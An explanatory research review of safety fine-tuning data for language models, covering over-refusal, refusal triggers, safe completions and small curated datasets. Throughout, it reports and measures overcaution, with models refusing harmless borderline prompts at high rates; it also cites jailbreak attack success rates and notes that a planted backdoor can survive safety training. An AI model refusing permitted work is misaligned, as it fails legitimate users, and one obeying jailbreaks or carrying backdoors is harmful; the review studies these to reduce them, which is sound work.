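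In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, in versions without built-in safety training, on about 7,400 preference pairs each. The models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of test prompts from categories that made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% for the other categories.

The individual categories follow this pattern only loosely:

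| Category | Share of training prompts (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 7.1 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 21.6 |
| Privacy violation | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 36.2 |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| Political campaigning | 1.7 | 43.5 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3 | 42.3 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 0.0 |

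Child sexual abuse was the rarest category in the training data, yet the models gave no harmful answers to prompts about it. Illegal activity was one of the most common categories, and they still gave harmful answers to more than a fifth of those prompts. Political campaigning and professional advice had few examples and very high rates of harmful answers, but people also disagree about what a model should refuse in those areas. The lack of a clear rule may therefore explain some of the failures that seem to come from a shortage of examples.

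Kumar and colleagues also greatly reduced harmful answers using the same data. They presented the pairs in stages from easy to hard and, between stages, updated the reference model, which preference training uses for comparison. Harmful answers fell to 7.5% in the rare categories and 4.4% in the others, so the shortage of examples was not a hard limit. However, the model still failed 1.7 times as often in the rare categories as in the others, only slightly down from 1.8 times before.

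Training data also needs to cover the different forms a request can take. The WildJailbreak model trained on direct prompts gave harmful answers to only 1.9% of direct requests, but it failed on more than half of the disguised ones. Neuwinger and colleagues found a similar gap in Olmo between English requests and their translations. A lack of knowledge about the subject is unlikely to explain either result. If training never includes a certain kind of input, failures on that input may persist however long training continues. This is how a planted backdoor can survive safety training that doesn't include its trigger.

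The best evidence that missing knowledge causes some failures comes from an experiment in *Equilibrate RLHF* that let the trained model look up information and asked it to check its own answers. Its safety score rose from 73% to 90% on fact-dependent prompts, but only from 88% to 91% on mixed prompts. We would expect this pattern if the model had lacked the relevant facts. However, the experiment changed two things at once, and asking the model to check an answer for safety could help even if it learned no new facts.

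An earlier paper by some of the same Alibaba researchers suggests that the facts are the more likely cause. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the two methods separately on harmless factual questions about law, health, ethics and other safety topics. Looking up information improved accuracy, especially for small models. Self-checking improved it by less than 5% and made OpenAI's o1 models worse, because models often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Still, a model that answers factual questions correctly may not respond safely to users, and a page about an illegal drug contains a warning as well as facts.

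The same tests suggest that some of the "missing" knowledge is in the model but hard to recall. Models did much better when the questions came with multiple-choice options. Guessing must account for some of that gain, but if recall is also a problem, safety training might help a model use knowledge it already has.

A result in *Equilibrate RLHF* is harder to reconcile with the missing-knowledge explanation. The paper kept the harmful things named in the training data separate from those in the test, so extra training examples could not have taught the model about the particular drugs or slurs on the test. Its score kept rising anyway. The model may have become better at using what it already knew, or it may have started treating unfamiliar names as signs of harm.

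Two names from the paper, acetaminophen and acetomorphine, would make a good test of this. The first is another name for paracetamol, and the second is a name for heroin. A model that hasn't learned the difference might treat both as medicines or, if it is overcautious, refuse to discuss either. Only a model that can distinguish them would help with acetaminophen and decline to recommend acetomorphine.

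Researchers could separate the two explanations more generally by first asking the model a neutral question about each substance or term it mishandles. If it describes the danger correctly, the problem is probably coverage, and a small number of similar training examples should help. If it doesn't, they could supply the missing fact without any instruction to check for safety. The 3,000 prompts in *SoSBench* (2025) would suit this experiment because they span six fields, including chemistry, medicine and pharmacology, and are written so that recognising the hazard takes specialist knowledge. If the fact alone makes the answer safe, a developer would do better to spend money on giving the model reliable information than on another 10,000 examples of refusals.

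## How safety training causes over-refusal and what reduces it

A refusal example doesn't show the model which part of the prompt was harmful, as with the murder question earlier. Suppose a user wants help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The deception is the only reason to refuse, but the example also links refusal to videos, products and the words "Can you help me", all of which appear in harmless prompts too. Models from LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 onwards have refused more borderline prompts after extra safety training. The main remedies show the model which parts of a prompt matter.

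### How harmless words become reasons to refuse

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless parts refusal triggers. To isolate the triggers, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B to refuse the original harmful prompts, while also training it on harmless ones.

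The model refused 4% of the rewritten prompts before this training and 71% afterwards. When the researchers made the rewrites vaguer, dropping the filing cabinet and leaving only "documents from an office environment", it refused 45%. Refusals therefore increased most on the prompts closest to the training data. In a similar test on Llama 2, the harmless prompts that the model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the harmless prompts it answered.

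Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this spread mathematically in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Training on a prompt x changes the model's weights, which also changes its response to another prompt x′. For a small update, the change in the probability of refusing x′ is roughly proportional to K(x′, x), which measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two prompts depend on its weights. K was high between harmful and borderline prompts and stayed high throughout ordinary safety training, so the model was learning to refuse without learning to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

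A hypothetical example shows how this affects a dose-response curve. The log-odds of refusal are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of refusing. Suppose they start at −4 for both harmful and borderline prompts, and that whenever they rise for harmful prompts, they rise 60% as much for borderline ones.

| Increase in log-odds for harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Borderline prompts refused (%) |
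|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 98.2 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 99.8 | 88.1 |

The last step prevents fewer than two harmful answers per hundred harmful prompts but adds 19 refusals per hundred borderline prompts. By then the violation rate has almost stopped falling, as it had for Llama-3.1-8B in the earlier experiment with bare refusals.

Over-refusal also appeared late in training in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024). Early in training, the Llama 7B and 13B models rarely refused borderline prompts but were not yet very safe. Safety and over-refusal then rose together. The later work by Lu, Xu and colleagues suggests that the tendency to over-refuse starts before the refusals become visible. Partway through training, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave good general answers, but its probability of giving a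 stock refusal had reached about 10% even for a question about how hurricanes form.

### Why stock refusals make it worse

Refusals tend to be worded alike. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that distinct two-word sequences made up 4.8% of the total in WildJailbreak's safety answers, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data. Word entropy was 9.18 for WildJailbreak and 12.05 for the general data. If the unit is bits, these values are equivalent to choosing evenly among about 580 words and about 4,200 words, respectively.

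WildJailbreak is the most repetitive of the three safety datasets that Liu and colleagues measured. In the other two, 10.3% and 15.2% of two-word sequences were distinct. Repetition can't be enough to cause over-refusal by itself, because the model trained on WildJailbreak's full mixture rarely refused disguised harmless prompts.

The same researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures with different shares of safety data. Their false-refusal measure rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% when safety data made up a tenth of the mixture, 86% at half and 97% when the mixture was all safety data. The steep early rise fits the idea that a small amount of safety data has a large effect. But a model trained without safety examples is unlikely to refuse 63% of harmless prompts, so the measure may be counting something besides refusals, and the trend is more reliable than the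 individual percentages.

*Refuse without Refusal* offers a better-controlled test because it keeps the harmful prompts fixed and changes only the form of the answers. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on 256 safety examples. MaliciousInstruct, like AdvBench, is a set of plainly harmful requests.

| Form of the safety answers | Borderline prompts answered (%) | Harmful answers, AdvBench (%) | Harmful answers, MaliciousInstruct (%) |
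|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reasons | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 45 | 2 | 4 |
| One of 15 refusal phrases, then reasons | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons, then refusal phrase | 56 | 2 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 65 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 75 | 4 | 5 |

The polite greeting did nearly as much damage as a refusal, even though it doesn't refuse anything. A likely explanation is that when a fixed opening appears only on safety answers, the model learns to produce it in response to an alarming word, and the rest of a safety answer follows. Opening with a reason that names the requested act makes this shortcut less useful, since the model has to work out what the user wants before writing the first sentence.

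Another experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* added the refusal phrase only to training answers whose prompts contained a particular word, such as "shoot". The other answers gave only reasons. With "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, such as taking photographs, down from 88%, and its answers to prompts about drugs or killing hardly changed. The effect was weaker for some words. Adding the phrase to "money" prompts cut answers to harmless money questions from 60% to 36%, but adding it to prompts containing any of the other four words also cut them to 42%. With 50 test prompts per word, the difference between 36% and 42% is three prompts.

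Removing the refusal phrase continued to help as the amount of safety data grew, but over-refusal still rose in most models.

| Borderline prompts answered (%) | Reasons only, 256 examples | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | Refusal phrase and reasons, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 71 | 67 | 66 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B | 76 | 71 | 69 | 66 | 48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68 | 67 | 59 | 59 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 70 | 58 | 56 | 37 |

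Training on reasons alone reduced safety unevenly when datasets were small. At 512 examples, Mistral trained this way gave harmful answers to 12% of MaliciousInstruct prompts, compared with 3% when the refusal phrase was included. By 2,048 examples, the two formats were within about a percentage point for all four models, so larger datasets seem to make up for the missing phrase on plain requests. On four tougher tests, many of them with disguised prompts, the two formats were about equally safe at 256 examples.

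Refusal phrases are only part of the cause. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham trained models without any refusals, penalising harmful answers instead. Over-refusal still rose, and for a given level of safety it was about as high as in models trained on ordinary refusals. Both methods used every alarming prompt in the safety data to teach the model to hold back, without teaching it when to help.

### The price of training on the hardest prompts

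Developers want to spend their safety budget on prompts that still draw harmful answers from the model. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) automated the search for these prompts in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 adversarial prompts and had three automatic judges vote on whether each answer was harmful. About half the prompts never produced a harmful answer, and five always did. The remaining 2,388 produced both harmful answers to learn from and at least one safe answer to imitate.

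The researchers then fine-tuned the model on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half, using its own safe answers as targets. For two more versions, they alternated the same prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, paired with helpful answers. The table gives results on unseen prompts.

| Training added to Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attack success rate (%) | Refusal of attack-like harmless prompts (%) | Refusal of plain harmless prompts (%) |
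|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary prompts only | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half and harmless look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random half and harmless look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

Training on adversarial prompts alone stopped most of the attacks that had previously succeeded, but the model then refused about a third of plain harmless prompts. On another set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, refusals rose from 20% to between 74% and 80%. The model trained on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts alone had also refused too many harmless prompts. Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts caused only a small part of the increase, so the adversarial data must have caused most of it.

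Adding the look-alikes undid much of this damage but also lost some of the safety gain. By the table's figures, moving from the original model to the random half with look-alikes added about two points of extra refusals for each point off the attack success rate. Switching to the hardest half with look-alikes added nearly seven for each further point, and then dropping the look-alikes added almost twelve. These are single training runs, so the exact ratios could easily change, but the steep rise shows diminishing returns when over-refusal is counted as a harm.

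Attacks from WildGuardMix, however, succeeded slightly more often against the model trained on the random half with look-alikes (4.4%) than against the original model (3.2%). Safety training also caused more over-refusal in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Adversarial training cut its attack success rate from 20.1% to about 1%, but it then refused 90% to 94% of attack-like harmless prompts, and still refused 52% to 72% after training with look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models have more trouble learning to tell attacks from harmless look-alikes.

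### Which harmless examples help

A few hundred harmless training examples can reduce over-refusal more than thousands if they resemble the harmful ones closely enough. Xue and colleagues turned their refusal triggers into 248 harmless examples and compared them with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca. After training with the Alpaca data, the uncensored Llama 3 model refused 57% of ordinary requests in the Koala test set and 96% of school maths problems. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 21% and 1%. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was higher with the matched examples (8.0%) than with the Alpaca data (1.4%), but both were far below the 85.7% before safety training.

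The comparison probably makes the matched examples look better than they are. Bianchi and colleagues also used 20,000 Alpaca examples, and their models could still follow general instructions, so the refusal of nearly every maths problem here suggests something unusual in the training set-up. The paper also states that its method brought refusals below their starting level, but its results for this model show more refusals than at the start on all five harmless tests.

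How closely the examples match seems to matter. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched examples with looser paraphrases, refusals on Koala rose to between 55% and 60%, while the attack success rate fell to about 4%. Close matches seem to correct the model precisely, but they weaken the link between refusal and the harmful prompts they came from.

Look-alikes can also make a model less safe, as Lu, Sinha and Varakantham found in 2024 when they added 3,335 of them to the data for Llama 7B. When they increased the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the model began to answer in languages other than English. Their method penalised harmful answers without including examples of safe ones, so the result may not apply to ordinary safety data.

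Writing thousands of convincing look-alikes by hand is slow, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) automated the work in *FalseReject*, producing 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. They extracted people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts, then had one language model write harmless prompts that sounded dangerous and another judge whether they were unsafe. They kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it and it passed a final check for harmlessness. About 15,000 prompts became training data, and human annotators checked another 1,100 for use as a test.

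Each training answer sets out a safe and an unsafe interpretation of the request, helps with the safe one and warns about the other. Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on these answers substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without compromising overall safety or general ability. But a model might learn from their fixed structure to begin by discussing risks whenever it sees an alarming word, given what a repeated greeting did in *Refuse without Refusal*. The training would then replace some unnecessary refusals with unnecessary caution.

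Scores on the FalseReject test also depend on how one counts such cautious answers. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 87.5% of the prompts but gave at least a safe partial answer to 99.7%. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, fully answered fewer than half. The test includes only prompts that at least one model refused, so these figures are weak evidence of how often users encounter over-refusal in practice.

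### Separating the prompts before teaching refusal

If over-refusal comes from the similarity K between harmful and borderline prompts, reducing K first should make later safety training more precise. Lu, Xu and colleagues tested this with contrastive training, which pulls the model's internal representations of similar items together and pushes those of different items apart. They used 500 harmful prompts and 250 borderline ones from XSTest, and updated only the layers up to about the middle of the network. They then ran ordinary safety training with 1,000 safety examples and 20,000 general ones.

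The table compares this with ordinary safety training and with simply adding the XSTest prompts to the training data. "Answered" is the share of OR-Bench's borderline prompts that the model answered, and "safe" is the share of harmful prompts that received a safe response.

| Model | Answered, ordinary (%) | Answered, XSTest added (%) | Answered, contrastive (%) | Safe, ordinary (%) | Safe, XSTest added (%) | Safe, contrastive (%) |
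|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 | 69 | 83 | 72 | 77 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 53 | 71 | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 | 59 | 85 | 93 | 91 | 91 |

Contrastive training worked much better with the same 250 borderline prompts. The smallest model became both safer and more helpful, and the other two lost only one or two points of safety. The gains were smaller, between 5 and 11 points, on PHTest, another set of borderline prompts that the models had not seen in training.

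The larger models lost general quality instead. An automatic judge preferred their answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained versions only about 46% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Llama-3-8B's score on the science quiz OpenBookQA also fell from 45% to 39%. Pushing representations apart may disturb knowledge that the model stores in the same layers.

Liu and colleagues added a term to the safety training objective to try to correct the model's internal representations. Their small Llama model's score on XSTest rose from 51% to 86%, and its HarmBench safety score rose from 74% to 84%. It is unclear how the term works, because they describe it as a penalty on variation concentrated in a few directions, but their formula rewards that concentration.

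### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI used its reward for safe partial answers, mentioned earlier, to train GPT-5 in 2025, and calls the method safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* defines the reward as

r = h × s,

where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high h either by doing what the user asked or by explaining the problem and offering a useful alternative. Multiplying the scores matters. If the reward were h + s, a perfectly helpful but dangerous answer would score 1, the same as a safe refusal that helped nobody. With multiplication, both score 0, and the model has to find an answer that is safe and useful.

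OpenAI's researchers trained two otherwise matched models, one with this reward and one with refusal training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest. In a separate comparison on prompts about illegal activity, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%.

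The evidence that it reduces over-refusal is weaker. Automatic graders rated the model only slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts. Its helpfulness score rose much more on malicious prompts, by over one point on a four-point scale, because the model now added explanations and alternatives to its refusals. It also gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious requests about illegal activity, though these failures were probably less severe.

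OpenAI had also relaxed its rules on such requests. The old rules required the model to refuse anything close to advice on wrongdoing, whereas the new ones allow a general overview of, for example, how car thieves operate. Some of the improvement may therefore come from accepting more kinds of answer. This probably does not explain all of it, because the human reviewers never saw the rules and still preferred the safe-completion model.

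*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives but doesn't change which prompts the model refuses, so it doesn't reduce over-refusal. Someone whose question about killing weeds is refused might get a more courteous response, but would still have to look elsewhere for the method.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Most of the over-refusal in these experiments was not necessary for safety. Changing only the wording of the same 256 safety answers raised the share of borderline prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 40% to 75%, while its rate of harmful answers differed by two or three percentage points.

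When a model cannot perfectly distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, refusing more readily prevents more harm but also blocks more legitimate users. Adding more refusals to the training data mainly makes the model refuse more readily. Contrastive training and harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones can help the model tell the two apart, which is how Qwen2.5-1.5B became both safer and more helpful. A developer whose violation rate has flattened will therefore often gain more from better harmless examples than from more refusals.

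No amount of data can separate two users who type the same words for different reasons. If 1% of the people who ask a chemistry question intend harm, a full answer helps that 1% and a refusal fails the other 99%. The right choice depends on how much damage the answer could do, which is for the developer to judge. A safe partial answer can reduce both problems, but it will still leave out details that some of the 99% had good reason to want.

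## Small selected datasets compared with large ones

A developer can spend a safety budget on collecting more examples or on selecting better ones. In a November 2026 comparison, 2,400 carefully assembled examples gave a better balance of safety and usability than 262,000 from WildJailbreak. Much of the advantage came from the harmless prompts in the small set. However, some of the larger datasets produced models that gave fewer harmful answers.

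### The same models on small and full datasets

The small dataset, Less is Safer, comes from *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026). Half of it pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, and the other half pairs borderline prompts with helpful ones. The researchers compared it with WildJailbreak and with two versions of TRIDENT, which has no harmless prompts. They trained models on each full dataset and on 2,400 random examples from it, which separates the effect of size from that of the source.

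All the runs used the same training settings and started from one of two models without safety training: Qwen3.5-9B-Base, or a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned to follow instructions from Alpaca. The combined score is

F = 2SU/(S + U),

where S is 100 minus the average percentage of harmful answers on six sets of harmful prompts, and U is 100 minus the average over-refusal on five tests. A model that refuses everything has a U of 0 and therefore scores 0.

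| Training data | Examples | Llama: harmful answers (%) | Llama: over-refusal (%) | Llama: score | Qwen: harmful answers (%) | Qwen: over-refusal (%) | Qwen: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 87.1 |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 71.5 | 10.2 | 33.2 | 76.6 |
| WildJailbreak, full | 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 79.4 | 10.1 | 28.5 | 79.7 |
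| TRIDENT-Core, random | 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 67.8 | 4.2 | 35.3 | 77.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, full | 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 3.9 | 37.4 | 75.8 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 64.3 | 5.1 | 35.4 | 76.9 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, full | 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 40.3 | 73.9 |

Using 109 times as much WildJailbreak data raised the Llama model's score by 7.9 points and the Qwen model's by 3.0. More TRIDENT data reduced harmful answers in all four comparisons, but in three of them it also increased over-refusal and lowered the score. Extra WildJailbreak data probably worked better because it includes harmless prompts, which also teach the model when to help.

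The setup somewhat favours the small dataset. Li and colleagues tuned the training settings on datasets of about that size, and they left out the general data that WildJailbreak's creators mixed with theirs. Two passes through 2,400 examples take 150 updates, while two passes through 262,000 take about 16,400, so the best learning rate for one may not suit the other.

### How much the selection contributes

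To choose harmful prompts, Li and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable concept, such as biological weapons or copyright law. If a feature is active in a share p of safety prompts and a share q of general ones, its safety score is

ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)).

A feature active in 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general prompts scores 3.0, while one active in 60% of safety prompts and 50% of general prompts scores 0.4. In practice, the method keeps every feature with a positive score and uses the size of the score only to break ties.

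The algorithm then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. A 17-word question about escaping punishment for corporate fraud ranked 8th because it covered several risks, while a 212-word request that repeatedly mentioned violent protest ranked 18,773rd.

In a separate test with 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, this method reduced harmful answers to an average of 8.9%, compared with 13.1% for random selection. However, a sample chosen to cover as few safety features as possible had a rate of 13.2%. If coverage explains the improvement, that sample should have done clearly worse than a random one.

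For the harmless half, Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote borderline prompts from OR-Bench until a separate safety classifier flagged them but Gemini itself still judged them harmless. Results for the Llama model suggest this half matters more than the selection of harmful prompts.

| 2,400 training examples | Harmful answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge | 2.3 | 52.0 | 64.3 |
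| Selected harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge | 2.1 | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 27.4 | 18.1 | 77.0 |
| Less is Safer (half of each) | 4.4 | 27.7 | 82.3 |

Without the harmless prompts, the selected examples scored lower than random ones. Adding harmful prompts helped less after the first 1,000. With 600, the model gave 55 harmful answers to 2,000 held-out prompts from the same source. With 1,000 it gave 20, and with 1,800 it gave 14.

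### What the small dataset gives up

Models trained on the small dataset gave more harmful answers on some tests than models trained on the large one. After training on the small Less is Safer dataset, the Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.3% of the plain harmful prompts in S-Eval and 26.2% of the disguised ones. With the full TRIDENT-Edge set, the figures were 2.5% and 8.8%. The Llama model showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps.

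The combined score partly hides this drawback. Starting from the Llama model's results, cutting over-refusal by one point raises the score by about 0.65, but cutting harmful answers by one point raises it by only 0.37. This is why the version trained only on harmless look-alikes could outscore every TRIDENT version even though it answered more than a quarter of harmful prompts. A developer whose model could cause serious harm would want to give harmful answers more weight.

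The small dataset's lead over WildJailbreak also depends heavily on one test. On the FalseReject prompts, the Llama model over-refused 10.5% of the time after training on Less is Safer and 48.7% after training on all of WildJailbreak. Li and colleagues modelled their method for writing harmless prompts on FalseReject's, so this test probably suits their data. Without the FalseReject test, WildJailbreak would lead on the Llama model by 82.4 to 79.5, and the small dataset's lead on the Qwen model would shrink from 7.4 points to 2.3.

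When Li and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with a version of the autoencoder they had trained further on safety text, the Llama score fell to 79.4, level with the full WildJailbreak set. A tie would still be a good result for a dataset that takes about one GPU-hour to train on.

### When more safety data does harm

Choosing examples matters most when some of the available data is bad. *DataRx* fine-tuned safety-trained models on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows average attack success rates.

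| Safety data added | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.7 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by category | 27.9 | 22.7 | 71.7 |
| BeaverTails, DataRx selection | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, DataRx selection | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Adding random BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe than adding no safety data. Some of the dataset's reference answers are unsafe. In one example, the user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the answer goes along with the request. Increasing the share of BeaverTails trains the model on more answers like this, which helps explain why attack success rose with that share.

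*DataRx* suggests that the rise that sometimes followed larger amounts of Aegis data may instead come from the model overfitting to the few kinds of risk in the sample. The researchers did not test this separately.

DataRx compares the model's own answer to each harmful prompt with the reference answer. It measures how much more the model's internal representation of each answer resembles typical refusals than typical compliance, then picks the examples with the largest gap between the two answers. It considers only examples whose reference answer is a refusal, and that filter probably accounts for much of the gain. For Llama, restricting BeaverTails to refusals and balancing the categories achieved more than two-thirds of DataRx's improvement over random selection.

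A cleaner experiment paired every training prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on prompts the model had previously answered unsafely reduced successful attacks more than training on prompts it had already refused. Examples of what the model already does therefore have a low marginal return. But better safety generally came with more over-refusal, as it did with the hard prompts in Gupta and colleagues' work.

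### From 40,000 examples to ten

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and training them to reason often makes them less safe. The datasets built to fix this quickly got smaller in 2025, from 40,000 examples in SafeChain to 15,000 in *RealSafe-R1* and 1,000 in STAR-1.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) began with about 530,000 harmful prompts and removed near-duplicates, leaving 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 answered each one by reasoning about a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the answers, and only 2,368 received full marks on all three criteria. The team cut these to 1,000 while keeping a spread of sources and harm categories.

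A 7-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 67.1% of harmful prompts after training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples, 70.6% after training on all 40,000, and 93.3% after training on STAR-1. Training on 1,000 lower-graded examples made by the same process as STAR-1 gave 83.9%, so both the kind of answer and the filtering seem to matter.

*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeated the SafeChain comparison and added its own 1,000 examples, each with a sentence stating whether the request is harmful.

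| Training data | Examples | 7B: harmful requests fulfilled (%) | 7B: borderline prompts answered (%) | 8B: harmful requests fulfilled (%) | 8B: borderline prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.1 | 99.6 | 79.4 | 99.6 |
| SafeChain | 1,000 | 70.6 | 98.4 | 72.2 | 99.2 |
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 72.1 | 99.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 22.3 | 66.8 | 17.5 | 78.0 |
| R1-Act | 1,000 | 17.1 | 69.6 | 9.8 | 88.0 |

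The extra 39,000 SafeChain examples made almost no difference. The smaller datasets prevented far more harm, but they also caused much more over-refusal.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, selected 700 examples from a 40,000-example WildJailbreak corpus. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse. In many unsafe reasoning models, this estimate stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. Their method, Cliff-as-a-judge, picks the prompts with the largest drop.

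On JailbreakBench, the 700 examples reduced the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% for the full corpus. On WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, the rate fell from 19.0% to 6.0%, compared with 2.0% for the full corpus. The small set achieved most of the reduction but left two to three times as many successful attacks as the full corpus. The main comparison does not include a random set of 700 examples, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the selection. The comparison also does not measure over-refusal.

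Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) used as few as ten examples for safety fine-tuning in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before this training, their 7-billion-parameter model answered 38.3% of harmful prompts safely and refused none of the borderline prompts in XSTest.

| Source of examples | Safe answers, about 1,000 examples (%) | Safe answers, 10 examples (%) | Borderline prompts answered, about 1,000 examples (%) | Borderline prompts answered, 10 examples (%) |
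|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5 | 89.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 |
| STAR-1 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 49.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-Act | 98.4 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 43.8 |

Ten examples were nearly enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, but it then refused between 48% and 70% of borderline prompts. Only the full R1-Act set, which includes harmless requests, substantially reduced over-refusal.

The larger sets also lowered accuracy on reasoning tests. With 1,000 DirectRefusal examples, average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When the model first rewrote the same examples in its own words, accuracy was 48.7% and safety was still 96.3%.

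### Whether training activates existing knowledge

In and colleagues think so little data is enough because the models can already identify harmful requests but fail to use that knowledge while reasoning, so training only has to activate it.

If so, an unsafe model should recognise harm when someone asks it directly. In and colleagues tested this with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and the reasoning models classified them about as well as ordinary safety-trained models did. Reminding their 7-billion-parameter model to judge each request before answering also reduced the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 80% to 55%.

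Very small interventions work in other experiments too. *SAFEPATH* trained reasoning models to start reasoning about harmful prompts with a fixed eight-token safety statement, which reduced harmful responses by up to 90%. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) used a single safety example to repair models that had been trained on 100 harmful ones. Safety examples written by different models gave attack success rates within one or two points of each other, as expected if the activation explanation is right.

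The explanation accounts less well for over-refusal. A model guided by knowledge of harm should still answer harmless requests, but after training on ten examples, the model refused about half or more of the borderline ones. Similarly, in an experiment in *R1-ACT*, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 25% of borderline prompts when trained only on harmful examples, all of which included the sentence that judges harm. Adding 100 harmless examples raised this to 88%. The harmful examples seem to have activated refusal in general, and the model needed harmless ones to learn when not to refuse.

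Lu and colleagues' account of over-refusal, in which refusal spreads to prompts that resemble harmful ones, predicts this result. To test the two accounts, researchers could ask the model whether each borderline prompt is harmful before training it on ten refusals. If the activation account is right, the model should mostly refuse the prompts it called harmful. If refusal spreads by similarity, the model should also refuse many it called harmless.

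Some of these models may also be recovering earlier safety training. The model in the ten-example experiment is a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the original answered 82.8% of the same harmful prompts safely. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports that reasoning training masks safety mechanisms without removing them. Ten examples may therefore be enough only because the developer had already trained the original model on many more. Recovery cannot explain every result, since Li and colleagues' Llama model had no earlier safety training and still improved quickly.

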